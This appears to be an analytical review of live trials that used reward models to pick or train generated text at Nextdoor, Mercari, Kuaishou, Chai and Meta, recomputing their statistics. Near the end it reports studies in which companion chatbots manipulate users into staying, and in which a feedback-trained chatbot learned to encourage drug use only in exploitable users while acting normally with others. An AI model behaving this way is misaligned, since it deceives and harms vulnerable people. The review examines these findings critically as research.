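For invitations to people who had not yet joined, GPT-4 wrote a paragraph about popular posts in the neighborhood and a marketing employee rewrote it. After a week, the sign-up rate for this invitation was 82% of the rate for the standard one. This result is much weaker evidence, because each group received fewer than 10,000 emails. With 5,000 emails and a 2% sign-up rate, for example, each group would produce about 100 sign-ups, and chance could easily account for an 18% gap. The difference had almost vanished after four weeks, but by then both groups had received three more emails with the standard text.

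The standard invitation had been through years of testing, and the old notifications used the words of real neighbors. ChatGPT might have done better against weaker baselines.

### The reward model's record on old tests

On pairs from Nextdoor's earlier A/B tests, the reward model was right 66.85% of the time, against 42.5% for prompted GPT-3.5.

ChatGPT's line won in only 40% of Nextdoor's data, so a rule that always chose the opening words would be right about 60% of the time. The reward model's real advantage is therefore about 7 points, not the 17 it has over random guessing. A rule that always chose ChatGPT's line would score about 40%, close to the result for the prompted model, GPT-3.5. It may have been biased toward the style of its own model family, though other patterns of error could give the same number.

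Two further figures show how the reward model reached its score. Its precision was 0.67, meaning that when it chose ChatGPT's line, that line had won 67% of the time. Its recall was 0.37, meaning that it found 37% of the cases where ChatGPT's line had won. Suppose the test set has the same 40% share of ChatGPT wins as the data as a whole. Then for every 100 posts:

- ChatGPT's line won for 40, and the model found 0.37 × 40 = 14.8 of them.
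- Those 14.8 make up 67% of the posts for which the model chose ChatGPT's line, so it chose that line for 14.8/0.67 = 22.1 posts.
- It was wrong on 7.3 of those 22.1, and it missed 25.2 posts where ChatGPT's line had won.

That makes 32.5 errors, or 67.5% accuracy. The reported 66.85% would match exactly if ChatGPT's line had won 41% of the test pairs, so the assumption looks sound.

The reward model kept the opening words for about 78% of posts and missed most of the cases where the other line did better. The 78% figure may have been different in live use, because Nextdoor's label rule had removed posts where the two lines did about equally well.

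### What the 1% lift shows

When the reward model chose a post's opening words, users in its test group saw the same subject line as the control group. The whole 1% gain in sessions must therefore come from the posts for which it chose ChatGPT's line. If those were 22% of posts, and all posts brought in similar numbers of sessions, ChatGPT's line raised sessions from them by about 4.5% (0.22 × 4.5% ≈ 1%).

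Showing ChatGPT's extracted line for every post changed sessions by −2.8%. The 22% of posts where the model accepted that line contributed +1 point, so the 78% where it rejected the line contributed −3.8 points, or about −4.9% per post. All of the improvement over prompting alone therefore came from using the neighbor's words in place of the rejected lines. These figures are rough, and they treat the separate trials as directly comparable.

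The fallback alone doesn't explain the result. If Nextdoor had used ChatGPT's subject line for a random 22% of posts, sessions would have fallen by about 0.6%. The reward model did 1.6 points better, so it evidently chose posts better than random selection would.

The reward model may only have recognized dull openings such as "Good morning neighbors", which almost any other wording would beat. The trial can't distinguish this from real skill at finding engaging text.

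A further trial could test whether the reward model helps by choosing better generated lines or by falling back on a post's opening words. ChatGPT would write five subject lines for each post. One group of users would get a line picked at random from the five, and another would get the line with the highest predicted score. Neither group would get the opening words as a subject line, so if the second group visited more, the reward model would be choosing better generated lines. Nextdoor could also test a rule that uses ChatGPT's line only for posts that open with a greeting, which would cost far less than a reward model.

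Nextdoor's trial also didn't test a prompted judge that could choose between ChatGPT's line and the opening words. The prompted arms had to show ChatGPT's line every time, while the reward model arm could use the opening words instead. In 2023 a prompted judge would probably have done badly, given its 42.5% accuracy. The best prompted judges have since become much better at predicting clicks on headlines, so the reward model's advantage might now be smaller.

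### Five candidates

Nextdoor came closer to testing the choice among generated lines when it increased the number of candidates. With best-of-5, the average predicted score of the winning line rose to 1.42 times that of a single sample. But Zeng and colleagues found no clear gain when they tested the larger set on users against the two-way choice between one ChatGPT line and the opening words.

Of the Nextdoor results, this one matters most for whether higher scores bring a better response. In the normal model, a reward model with this accuracy would gain roughly twice as much with five candidates as with two. If that had happened here, the lift would have risen from about 1% to about 2%.

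Zeng and colleagues blame noise in the experiment, because the groups didn't share a cache of subject lines. With separate caches, two groups can get different ChatGPT lines for the same post even if their systems are identical, so some of the difference between the groups may be unrelated to the number of candidates.

This explanation is plausible but probably accounts for only a little of the noise. Suppose the click rates of ChatGPT's lines for one post have a standard deviation of 10% of their average, and each group receives 300 emails about that post with a 5% click rate. Chance in who clicks gives each group's measured rate a standard deviation of about 25% of its average. Giving each group a separate line adds only about a sixth to that variance. The extra noise also favors neither group, so it can make a gain harder to detect but doesn't reduce the gain itself.

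Another explanation is that the reward model, trained only on pairs of a ChatGPT line and an opening, was poor at ranking several ChatGPT lines against each other.

Adding candidates can also make the opening words win less often. Suppose one ChatGPT line outscores them for 22% of posts. The best of five such lines could outscore them for as few as 22% of posts, if a post's five lines tend to score all above or all below the opening words, or as many as 71%, if every line has the same independent chance of outscoring them. Some of the new winners would be weak lines that scored well by chance. Since ChatGPT's lines did worse than the opening words on average, choosing these weak lines could cancel part of the benefit from better lines on other posts.

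Nextdoor's *Unlock the value of generative AI with local data* (2024), an article for advertisers, says that the company generates a few variations and shows the one with the highest score. The 2024 paper, however, attributes the reported lift to a choice between two subject lines, one of which was in a neighbor's own words.

### How many emails a trial needs

A real gain from five candidates could also have been too small to detect. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) gives a common rule for the size of each group in an A/B test:

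n = 16σ²/θ²

Here σ² is the variance of a single observation and θ is the difference the company wants to detect. The 16 is a rounded constant that gives about an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size at the 5% significance level.

For example, a 1% lift would raise a 5% click rate to 5.05%, so the difference θ is 0.0005. Each email counts as 1 if the person clicks and 0 otherwise, so σ² is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The rule gives 16 × 0.0475/0.0005², or about 3 million emails per group. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) points out that relative lifts need a slightly different formula, because the control group's rate is itself an estimate. For a 1% lift, this changes the answer by only about 1%.

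| Lift on a 5% click rate | Emails needed per group |
|---|---|
| 6.5% | 72,000 |
| 2.8% | 390,000 |
| 1% | 3.0 million |
| 0.5% | 12 million |
| 0.25% | 49 million |

Detecting a lift half as large takes four times as many emails. A fairly small test was therefore enough for Nextdoor to see that ChatGPT's first subject lines were worse, but confirming the 1% lift took a large one. With nearly 85 million users, the company could send 3 million emails per group. If the extra candidates had added only a quarter of a percent, it would have needed nearly 100 million emails across the two groups.

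The real requirement is probably higher. The rule treats every email as independent, but one person may receive many emails and ignore all of them. Session counts also vary more than clicks do, because some people visit many times a day and many visits are unrelated to the emails.

Mercari, a Japanese marketplace for second-hand goods, encountered this limit when it tested prompting alone. *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (Jobson, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on more than a million people who had recently stopped using the app. The control group's subject lines named the first recommended item and said that other items were on sale. For the other group, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote subject lines that reflected the theme of all the recommendations, at an estimated cost of $300 a week.

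The open rate rose by 0.46%. The reported test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.26 points and a 95% interval from −0.05% to 0.97%, so the true effect could be zero or as large as Nextdoor's. Jobson and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with more statistical power.

At Mercari, clicks on the items inside the emails rose by a statistically significant 24%, although the same recommendation system chose the items for both groups. Jobson and colleagues suggest that the generated subject lines gave people a clearer idea of what the email contained. But the group with generated lines also received 0.9% fewer emails, a gap far too large to be chance, so the recipients in the two groups may have differed slightly. The share of people who bought something did not detectably change.

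The email subject lines that Mercari generated by prompting a language model did no visible harm, unlike ChatGPT's at Nextdoor. Mercari's lines replaced a fixed template, which is probably easier to match than the neighbors' own words that ChatGPT's lines replaced.

### Training the generator on the same feedback

Nextdoor also fine-tuned a generator, hoping to produce better subject lines directly. The lines scored well, but mostly because the generator had learned to copy the post's opening words, which were the baseline. Nextdoor's data made this easy to learn, since the opening words won 60% of the comparisons. A generator that copies the baseline will always perform about as well as the baseline, and it gives a reward model little to choose from.

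*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) cites a case in which fine-tuning had a different result. Angelopoulos and colleagues trained models on A/B test results to write email subject lines, and these lines got higher click rates than human-written ones.

Kuaishou's push notification system combines a fine-tuned generator with a reward model on a much larger scale. Bie and colleagues trained the generator on more than 70,000 past notifications, keeping those with good click rates and few signs that viewers disliked the video. Their reward model was right on 73.6% of test pairs. Accuracy ranged from 70% for the quarter of pairs with the most similar click rates to 79% for the quarter with the largest differences.

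In a live test, the system replaced 85% of Kuaishou's machine-written notifications in this category, and the click rate on the replaced ones rose by 14.1%. Across all notifications for public videos, including those written by people, the click rate rose by 4.0%. The number of daily users rose by 0.067%.

Kuaishou's gains in click rate are much larger than Nextdoor's 1% lift in sessions, though its gain in daily users is smaller than Nextdoor's 0.4% gain in weekly users. All of Kuaishou's gains combine the effects of a new generator and an added reward model. The old notifications came from DeepSeek V3, a 671-billion-parameter model that used retrieved material but had no reward model to choose among its outputs. No group of users received a single, unselected notification from the new generator, so the trial didn't measure how much selection contributed.

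Bie and colleagues compare generators with and without fine-tuning. The reward model scored the best new notification above the old one for 44% of videos before fine-tuning and 83% afterwards. This rise is in predicted scores, not clicks, and a generator can raise the percentage by writing better notifications or by writing ones that the reward model overrates.

Kuaishou also tried a reward model twice as large. It was slightly more accurate on old pairs (73.8% against 73.6%), but the smaller model gained more clicks when the company compared the two on live traffic. The 0.2-point difference in accuracy is probably noise.

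### Monitoring and the age of the models

Nextdoor's daily check of its reward model continues the original experiment on a small scale. One small group of users always receives the post's opening words as the subject line, and another always receives ChatGPT's subject line. The reward model doesn't affect what either group sees, so the new data include ChatGPT lines that it would have rejected. A company that logged only the winning lines would not discover good lines that its model had missed.

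The threshold for retraining, a 10% fall in accuracy, is rather lenient. If the fall is relative, retraining starts at 60.2% accuracy, when the model has lost nearly all of its advantage over always choosing the opening words. A stricter threshold would need more data per day. The standard error of the measured accuracy is almost 7 points with 50 new posts, as large as the fall that triggers retraining, and about 1.5 points with 1,000.

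Monitoring the reward model's accuracy also can't show whether the lift in sessions has lasted. Users may tire of a style that once drew clicks, and then both subject lines could lose appeal while the model still picked the better one. Checking the lift would require keeping a control group and, for an effect of 1%, sending it millions of emails.

The models in these trials are very old. According to the 2023 paper, the reward model was based on ada, OpenAI's smallest GPT-3 model. The 2024 paper by Zeng and colleagues lists GPT-3.5 instead but reports the same accuracy to two decimal places, so one of the descriptions is probably a mistake. OpenAI shut down ada on January 4, 2024 and scheduled the shutdown of GPT-3.5 Turbo for October 23, 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models.

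Ada was also very cheap to train, at $0.40 per million tokens (pieces of words), so four passes through 50,000 examples of 200 tokens each would have cost about $16. Collecting the clicks was surely the greater burden for Nextdoor, because half of the users in those experiments received a subject line that was on average worse.

Newer generators may write better subject lines than ChatGPT did in 2023, so the −6.5% and −2.8% results are poor forecasts of what prompting would achieve today. A better generator could reduce the need for the reward model or give it better candidates to choose from. Nextdoor has not published a repeat of the trial with current models. Anyone repeating it would have to train the reward model differently, since OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new customers and will stop accepting new training jobs from existing ones on January 6, 2027.

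## The Chai trials of chatbot replies

Chai is an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Every candidate reply at Chai came from the same generator, whereas Nextdoor's reward model could choose a neighbor's own words instead of generated text. If users responded better to the selected replies, the reward model must have been able to pick out the better texts from that one generator.

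Irvine and colleagues used a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels, as the generator. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations had made the replies bland. The generator wrote four replies at each turn, and a reward model, usually the smallest version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), picked one. A control group talked to the same chatbot without selection.

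Most of the trials measured conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a session. They ran for twelve hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions by then. Because Chai's users changed over the year, the researchers reported only differences from the control group in the same trial. Other trials followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days and measured retention, which a Chai Research blog post on this work defines as the share of new users who send at least one message on day 30.

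Conversation length is a sensitive measure because the reward model chooses every reply in a conversation. According to the blog post, a conversation contained about 11 chatbot replies. If each reply has the same 1 in 11 chance of being the last, 90.9% of users continue after each one. If selection raised that to 92.6%, the average conversation would grow by 24%, to 13.6 replies. Chai's percentages therefore aren't comparable with Nextdoor's 1% lift in sessions, where the reward model made one choice per email.

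### More candidates and more data

Increasing the number of candidates from four to eight lengthened conversations by 6.9% (±1.3), and from four to sixteen by 13.6%. Extra candidates can't do this unless the scores carry some information about users. Nextdoor found no clear gain from adding candidates, so the Chai result is much better evidence that higher scores bring a better response.

The relative size of the gains also fits the theory. In the normal model, going from four candidates to sixteen should bring 1.9 times the gain of going from four to eight, and Chai measured 2.0 times. Conversation length shows no sign of overoptimization up to sixteen candidates, but Irvine and colleagues report no retention results for eight or sixteen.

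More training data also lengthened conversations. The researchers trained reward models on between 62,000 and 24 million examples, and each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points to the gain in length. With 24 million examples, conversations were about 50% longer than without a reward model, though about 14 points of that gain came from a change in how the researchers formatted the conversation for the reward model.

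A tenfold increase in the reward model's size added only about 5 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. The smallest GPT-2 model lengthened conversations by 28.0%, the version with 774 million parameters by 33.0% and the one with 1.5 billion by 32.8%. The choice of model family mattered more when data were scarce. A small GPT-2 model trained on 125,000 examples lengthened conversations by 8.8%, while a RoBERTa model of the same size, trained on slightly more data, lengthened them by 0.8%.

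Adding data was probably the cheapest of these improvements for Chai. The app served over 70 million replies a day, so 24 million examples amount to about eight hours of traffic. A company pays for training once, but going from four candidates to sixteen quadruples the cost of generating every reply.

### The cost of waiting

Irvine and colleagues also delayed replies on purpose. One extra second shortened conversations by 3.0%, and two seconds shortened them by 6.1%. At that rate, a delay of about 2.3 seconds would cancel the gain from increasing the number of candidates to eight. The trials of eight and sixteen candidates ran on the live app, so their results presumably already include the effect of any extra waiting. The researchers don't report how long users waited.

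Chai Research kept four candidates for its later experiments as a compromise between quality, computing cost and delay. It couldn't test 32 or more because users would have had to wait too long.

Selection also prevents a chatbot from showing its reply word by word as it is generated, because the reward model has to score complete replies first. In Latent Space's interview *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, Chai's chief executive William Beauchamp explains that if users can start reading immediately, a service can take ten seconds to generate a reply instead of four, which leaves time for a much larger generator. Chai gave up that option to generate sixteen candidates for each reply. A company deciding whether to use best-of-N in a chatbot should therefore compare it with single replies from both the same model and a larger one.

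### Conversation length and retention

One trial compared three reward models, all small GPT-2 models trained on different labels. The first predicted whether the conversation would continue, the second whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different one, and the third whether both would happen. Each group of new users kept the same version of the chatbot for thirty days, and the table shows the changes relative to a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

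| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies users asked to replace | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

All three reward models improved retention. Irvine and colleagues don't publish the retention rates, but if 10% of the control group came back on day 30, a 30.3% improvement would mean about 13% did. In groups of 10,000, that would be about 1,300 people instead of 1,000, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

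Predicting whether the user would continue produced the longest conversations but improved retention the least. Predicting that the user wouldn't ask for another reply improved retention by twice as much. This 12.6-point gap is between two and three standard errors, depending on how much of the error comes from the shared control group, so it is probably real. The evidence that predicting replacement requests helps retention is therefore fairly strong. Combining the two labels improved retention by another 5.6 points, but that difference could easily be noise, so it is unclear whether adding the continuation signal helps further.

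One possible reason is that users who request another reply are judging that particular reply, while people stop chatting for many reasons unrelated to it. A reply can also prolong a conversation by asking a question or provoking the user, without making the user want to come back. A similar signal in the BlenderBot study favored both kinds of reply.

If the second reward model worked by sparing users bad replies, its users should have asked for the fewest replacements, but the share fell by about the same amount in all three groups. Average conversation length also depends on who stays, because a chatbot that brings back mildly interested people adds their short conversations to the average. The 3.6% gain may therefore understate how much longer any given person talked.

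Chai usually gave a reward model a thirty-day test only if it beat the previous best on conversation length. In a twelve-hour trial with 12 million training examples per label, the continuation label lengthened conversations by 50.9% and the replacement label by 20.6%. Under the usual rule, the replacement label would never have reached a retention test, even though it turned out to be better for retention.

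A shorter retention test would also have underestimated the benefit. The percentage gain in retention grew throughout the month for all three reward models, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days. If users had merely enjoyed the novelty of the selected replies, the gain should have shrunk.

### Star ratings and a second chatbot

Irvine and colleagues trained three more reward models on users' star ratings. A model that predicted whether users would give at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7% (±2.5), and one that predicted whether they would give at least three lengthened them by 9.8% (±2.6). A model that predicted whether they would give the maximum of four stars had no clear effect, at 1.2% (±2.5). The researchers conclude that avoiding poor replies matters more than finding the top-rated ones.

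Chai didn't report how the star-rating models affected retention. Star ratings are the closest thing in its data to users saying whether they liked a reply, and the label that replaced them had also looked unimpressive when judged only by conversation length. So a reward model trained on stars might have done better in a thirty-day test.

The researchers tried their reward model on Pygmalion, another fine-tuned version of GPT-J, to check whether the gain depended on one generator. The table compares conversation length with that of their own chatbot without reply selection.

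| Generator | Without reward model | With reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chai's own | – | +36.9% |
| Pygmalion | +16.4% | +54.3% |

Selection lengthened Pygmalion's conversations by 33%, almost as much as the 37% for Chai's own generator. In this trial, adding the reward model also lengthened conversations more than switching to a better generator did. But both generators were versions of the same 6-billion-parameter model, so the trial can't show whether the gain would carry over to a different or much stronger one.

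### How far to trust the numbers

The trials had large randomized groups, and the main effects are many times larger than their reported errors. The exact percentages are less reliable. The same small reward model lengthened conversations by 28.0% in one trial and by 36.9% in another, a difference of nearly three standard errors. In the thirty-day trial, a reward model of the same size with the same label lengthened them by only 16.8%. Users and times of day varied between trials. The reported errors may also be too small if they treat several sessions by one person as independent.

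The preprint is unfinished. It has placeholders for the benefit of one label setting ("X%") and the size of one dataset ("X M"), and it omits the error for the sixteen-candidate result. A bold note to discuss why GPT-2 beat RoBERTa remains in the text. The abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in the results is 54%, part of which came from switching to Pygmalion. These flaws don't invalidate the trials, but other researchers had evidently not checked the text closely.

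The researchers worked for or with Chai, which had a commercial interest in the method. They released their models and an anonymized dataset, so others can train similar reward models, but only Chai can repeat the trials on its users.

The generator is also very weak by current standards, so the trials don't show how much the same kind of selection would help a modern chatbot. The generator presumably wrote many poor replies, which made it easy for the reward model to help. A modern chatbot makes fewer obvious mistakes, so selection might help it less. But selection might help more if the reward model is stronger and the good candidates differ in ways that users care about.

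### Later work at Chai

*Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports later trials on the same app. It compares three generators of 6 to 13 billion parameters with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which it lists at 175 billion. All three small generators used reward-model selection, and GPT-3.5 apparently didn't. Users were still less engaged with each small generator than with GPT-3.5, so selection didn't make up for the difference in size, though a single reply from GPT-3.5 took far more computation.

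When the researchers picked one of the three small generators at random to write each reply, both engagement and retention were higher than with GPT-3.5. The paper is inconsistent about whether each group had 5,000 or 10,000 users. It also had no group without selection, so it doesn't show how much the reward model contributed. But the result suggests a limit of choosing replies one at a time. Users may value variety within a conversation, and a reward model that picks the best reply at each turn could keep picking the same kind.

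Beauchamp says in the interview that Chai also replaced most of its thirty-day tests with ratings from about 5,000 users for each new model, which arrive in around three hours. This lets a small team try at least 100 models a week. There is good reason to keep checking such ratings against retention, because a fast measure had already pointed to the wrong label in Chai's comparison of labels.

He acknowledges a related problem with judging quality by what users enjoy. Users laugh when a chatbot swears, so he could make any language model "20% funnier" by training it to swear, but he questions whether the improvement would be real or superficial.

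Chai Research has also moved beyond selecting among replies, and now reports continued gains from using reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek V4 Pro, a generator with 1.6 trillion parameters. Its blog post on the 2023 trials had already described such training as a way to get the benefit of best-of-N while generating only one reply.

### More use and more benefit

Conversation length and retention measure how much people use a chatbot. Someone who returns to an entertainment app after a month probably enjoys it, so retention is some evidence of benefit. It is weaker evidence for a companion chatbot that people turn to when they are lonely or distressed, because they may come back out of dependence.

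One weakness of the continuation label is that it counts a reply to "I should go to bed" as good if it makes the user stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how several companion apps, including Chai, respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged a few messages and announced that it was leaving. The study sorted the manipulative responses into six types, including replies that implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot or pressed the user with questions. Chai's trials don't show whether its reward model favored such replies, but a model trained on continuation would tend to favor them if they kept users talking.

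In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used feedback to train the generator itself, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot. They trained it repeatedly on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, some users wanted encouragement for harmful behavior, such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to provide it within a few rounds. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. Filtering the training data with another language model helped somewhat, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

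These users were simulated, and the researchers deliberately made some of them easy to exploit. Choosing among four candidates also can't make any kind of reply more than four times as common, while repeated training has no such limit. The experiment is therefore a better warning about Chai's later use of reinforcement learning than about its 2023 trials.

Research on companion apps is mixed on whether more use is good for people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness, in one case about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned person. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, which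 it links to less contact with other people. This correlation may also arise because people turn to companions more when their lives are getting worse.

*Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports that Chai did not direct users to help between July and September 2025 when it detected self-harm in their messages. Chai sent messages it flagged as inappropriate to a separate model, which told users that their messages were inappropriate. The company has since outlined changes to how it handles messages linked to certain harms. eSafety doesn't connect its findings to the reward model, but a distressed person who kept writing and returned a month later would have counted as a success in the 2023 trials.

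Chai could use the same randomized design to measure whether selection benefits users. After thirty days, it would need to survey the groups with and without selection, including people who had stopped using the app, about their loneliness, sleep and time with friends.

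## Trials of advertising and marketing text

A company that sends the same marketing email to millions of people can try many versions on real users and keep the best. The reward model then only has to help produce a shortlist that contains a good text.

Lee and colleagues ran three live trials of this approach at Meta. The largest tested a promotional email with 5.1 million recipients. It compared 50 versions, 10 written by people and 40 by a generator guided by a reward model. They measured the open rate, the share of recipients who opened the email.

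### Writing and ranking the candidates

The reward model was a small one, a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and it learned from the same advertiser's past A/B tests. Its training method comes from *Causal Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra. Suppose three texts in one test had open rates of 10%, 12% and 14%. The model takes the 12% text as a starting point and learns to prefer a change to the 14% text over a change to the 10% text. If M is the starting text, H the better one and L the worse one, then

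P(H beats L, given M) = σ(s(H; M) − s(L; M))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, except that the score s also depends on the text the candidate would replace. On his CV, Lee describes the language model in *Causal Alignment* as a "policy improvement operator", which here means that it takes an existing marketing text and returns a better one. The paper used the reward model to re-rank the improved texts. The trained model's email subject lines beat human-written ones, but that comparison can't show whether the training did better than prompting alone.

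Meta's system uses the reward model earlier, during generation. In each run, the generator writes five versions of a human-written text and the reward model ranks them. The generator uses the ranking to write a critique of what the higher-ranked texts do well and what to avoid, and writes five more versions based on that critique. The reward model then ranks all ten.

The system does many such runs in parallel and sends the top text from each to human reviewers. Each generated email in the trial had therefore ranked first among 10 candidates, although the last five candidates weren't independent of the first five.

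### Testing 50 emails at once

Splitting the recipients equally among 50 emails would send many people a weak one, so Lee and colleagues used Thompson sampling, which sends more recipients the texts most likely to be the best. The system splits the first batch of recipients equally, then calculates a probability distribution for each text's true open rate. If n people received a text and s of them opened it, the distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), assuming all open rates were equally likely beforehand. It is centred close to s/n and gets narrower as n grows.

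The system can find the chance that each text is the best by drawing a random open rate from every text's distribution, noting which is highest, and repeating this thousands of times. A text with the highest rate in 30% of the draws goes to 30% of the next batch. Suppose two texts each go to 1,000 people, and 100 open the first and 115 the second. The second is better with a probability of about 86%, so it goes to 86% of the next batch. The first still goes to the other 14%, in case its lower open rate was due to chance.

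Once the test begins, the reward model's scores do not affect how traffic is divided. LOLA, the method that Ye and colleagues tried on Upworthy's headlines, instead combines predictions with incoming clicks.

Lee and colleagues simulated the live test using their recorded open rates. With the 10 human-written emails and the 30 highest-scoring generated ones, both an equal split and Thompson sampling usually found an email that beat the best human one within about 10,000 impressions, but Thompson sampling lost fewer opens during the test. If the average human-written email had an open rate of 10%, their results imply that the best generated one would have 14.8%. Over 100,000 emails, an equal split would average about 10.3% and Thompson sampling about 13.2%. Nearly all of the opens still lost under Thompson sampling are lost in the first batch, which has to include every weak text.

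In the simulation, when the shortlist held only the 10 highest-scored generated emails, neither method ever found one that beat the best human email, because the shortlist didn't contain any.

### How much better the best emails were

In the first email trial, the best generated email had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human-written one, and the six best emails were all generated. The best generated text also beat the best human-written one by 46.7% in a trial of push notifications with 13 texts, and by 36.2% in a second email trial with 32 texts.

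Lee and colleagues mention no correction for picking the best of many noisy measurements, which tends to overstate the winner. The overstatement is probably small here. If the first batch was a third of the recipients, each email went to about 34,000 people. For an open rate p measured on n people, the standard error as a fraction of p is

√((1 − p)/(n·p))

With an open rate of 10%, the standard error is 1.6% of that rate. The luckiest of 40 emails would be about 2.2 standard errors, or 3.5%, above its true rate. Even with an open rate of 1%, luck would add only about 12%. The later batches could give a more accurate estimate, since the open rate of an email that won the first batch by luck would fall in the second.

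The generator also had 40 attempts and the human writers only 10. This probably increased the lead, but it doesn't fully explain it. Ten emails drawn at random from the 40 would have an 85% chance of including at least one of the six that beat every human email. They would have only a 25% chance of including the best one, so a contest with equal numbers would usually have produced a smaller lead.

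The typical generated email was no better than the typical human-written one. Of the 50 emails, 22 beat the human average, and people wrote at least two of those, so at most half of the generated emails beat it. The human-written emails performed similarly to one another, as the simulation results imply that the best was only about 2% above their average. The large gain came from a few unusual generated emails, and Meta needed the live test to find them.

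Opening an email is also an early step toward a purchase. Lee and colleagues don't report sales, which are noisier and take longer to measure.

### How much the reward model contributed

The email with the highest predicted score ranked 43rd of 50 with users, below the average for human-written emails, and the email that did best with users ranked only 19th by predicted score. A top score often partly reflects scoring error, as the theory predicts. Lee and colleagues argue that the reward model is still good for making shortlists, because its top 30 contained five of the six emails that beat the best human-written one.

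But 30 is more than half of 50, so a random shortlist would also contain most of them. There are C(50,6) = 15,890,700 equally likely ways to place six emails in a random ranking of 50. The probability that at least five are in the top 30 is

[C(30,5) × 20 + C(30,6)] / C(50,6) = (2,850,120 + 593,775) / 15,890,700 ≈ 0.22

A random ranking would therefore do at least as well 22% of the time. The table shows how many of the six emails were on shortlists of different lengths.

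| Length of shortlist | Found by the reward model | Expected from a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 5 | 3.6 |

The top 10 could also have missed all six by chance, since a random ranking would do so 24% of the time. The top 30 held 16 of the 22 emails that met the easier standard of beating the human average, and a random ranking would do at least as well 9% of the time. The evidence that the scores could order these 50 emails is weak. It is weaker still if the reward model placed most human-written emails at the bottom, because 30 emails drawn at random from the 40 generated ones would contain at least five of the six 53% of the time.

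The reward model may still have been useful, because it had already filtered the generated emails, and the candidates it rejected never reached users. Similarly, a university that admits only students with high test scores may find that the scores hardly predict its students' grades, even if they would have predicted grades well across all applicants.

None of the three trials included a comparison group of emails written by the same generator without the reward model's guidance, such as the first version from each run, so it is unclear how much the reward model contributed. The gains could have come largely from a capable generator, many attempts and a live test. If so, prompting and testing would have done about as well without a reward model.

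An offline test gives some evidence that the guidance helped. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on separate sets of past experiments. One guided the rewriting, and the other, the held-out model, scored the results. The table shows the average gain in score over the first set of generated texts.

| Scored by | One round of rewriting | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding model | 0.317 | 0.330 | 0.277 |
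| Held-out model | 0.355 | 0.221 | 0.160 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gain of 0.355 means a 59% predicted chance of beating a text from the first set. After a second round, the guiding model's score rose slightly but the held-out score fell, a sign of overoptimization. Meta therefore used one round in its live trials.

The held-out model is only a substitute for users, and it was trained on the same kind of data as the guiding model. If both overrate a certain style, text in that style will score as an improvement. The test also lacked a control in which the generator received the list in random order. Some of the gain may come from asking a generator to criticise and revise its work, which needs no reward model.

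The approach also needs a lot of traffic and a history of similar experiments. It suits a promotional email that goes to millions of people, but not Nextdoor's subject lines, which go out about 600 times each.

### Training the generator on clicks at Facebook

A company that has trained its text generator on clicks can produce better texts without testing dozens of versions of each. The largest published trial of this kind tested AdLlama, an ad generator that Jiang and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning. The trial took place in a Meta tool where advertisers enter their ad text, receive suggested variations, and choose which ones to run.

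The comparison group had the same tool, but with a model trained to imitate curated ads, some written by a larger language model and some by human contractors. AdLlama was that model with further training against the click-based reward model, so the trial isolates the effect of the further training quite well.

The trial doesn't show that clicks were essential, because no group had a generator trained on another signal, such as annotators' preferences. It also can't show whether training was better than best-of-N selection, because no group got selection with the same reward model. Both generators were based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the trial ran from February to April 2024, so a current model with a good prompt might do better than either.

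The reported 6.7% increase in click-through rate has a p-value of 0.03 and a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so it is fairly clear that the rate rose, but uncertain by how much. The raw rates were 3.04% for the comparison group and 3.44% for AdLlama, a larger increase of 13%. These raw rates count every view equally, so a few large advertisers can strongly influence them. The 6.7% figure is probably the better estimate because it comes from a regression that adjusts for advertisers' earlier click rates, budgets and industries.

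AdLlama may also have raised click rates partly by getting advertisers to use more texts. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more ad variations, though no more ads. Meta's delivery system favors the variations that do well, so an ad with more variations can get more clicks even if the average text is no better. This effect alone is probably too small to explain the result. If the texts for one ad have click rates with a standard deviation of 10% of their average, going from three texts to about three and a half would raise the expected best click rate by roughly 1%.

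The 6.7% may also understate the benefit because it is an average over everyone who had access to the tool, including any advertisers who ignored or edited its suggestions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a future reward model could also account for how likely advertisers are to select a text.

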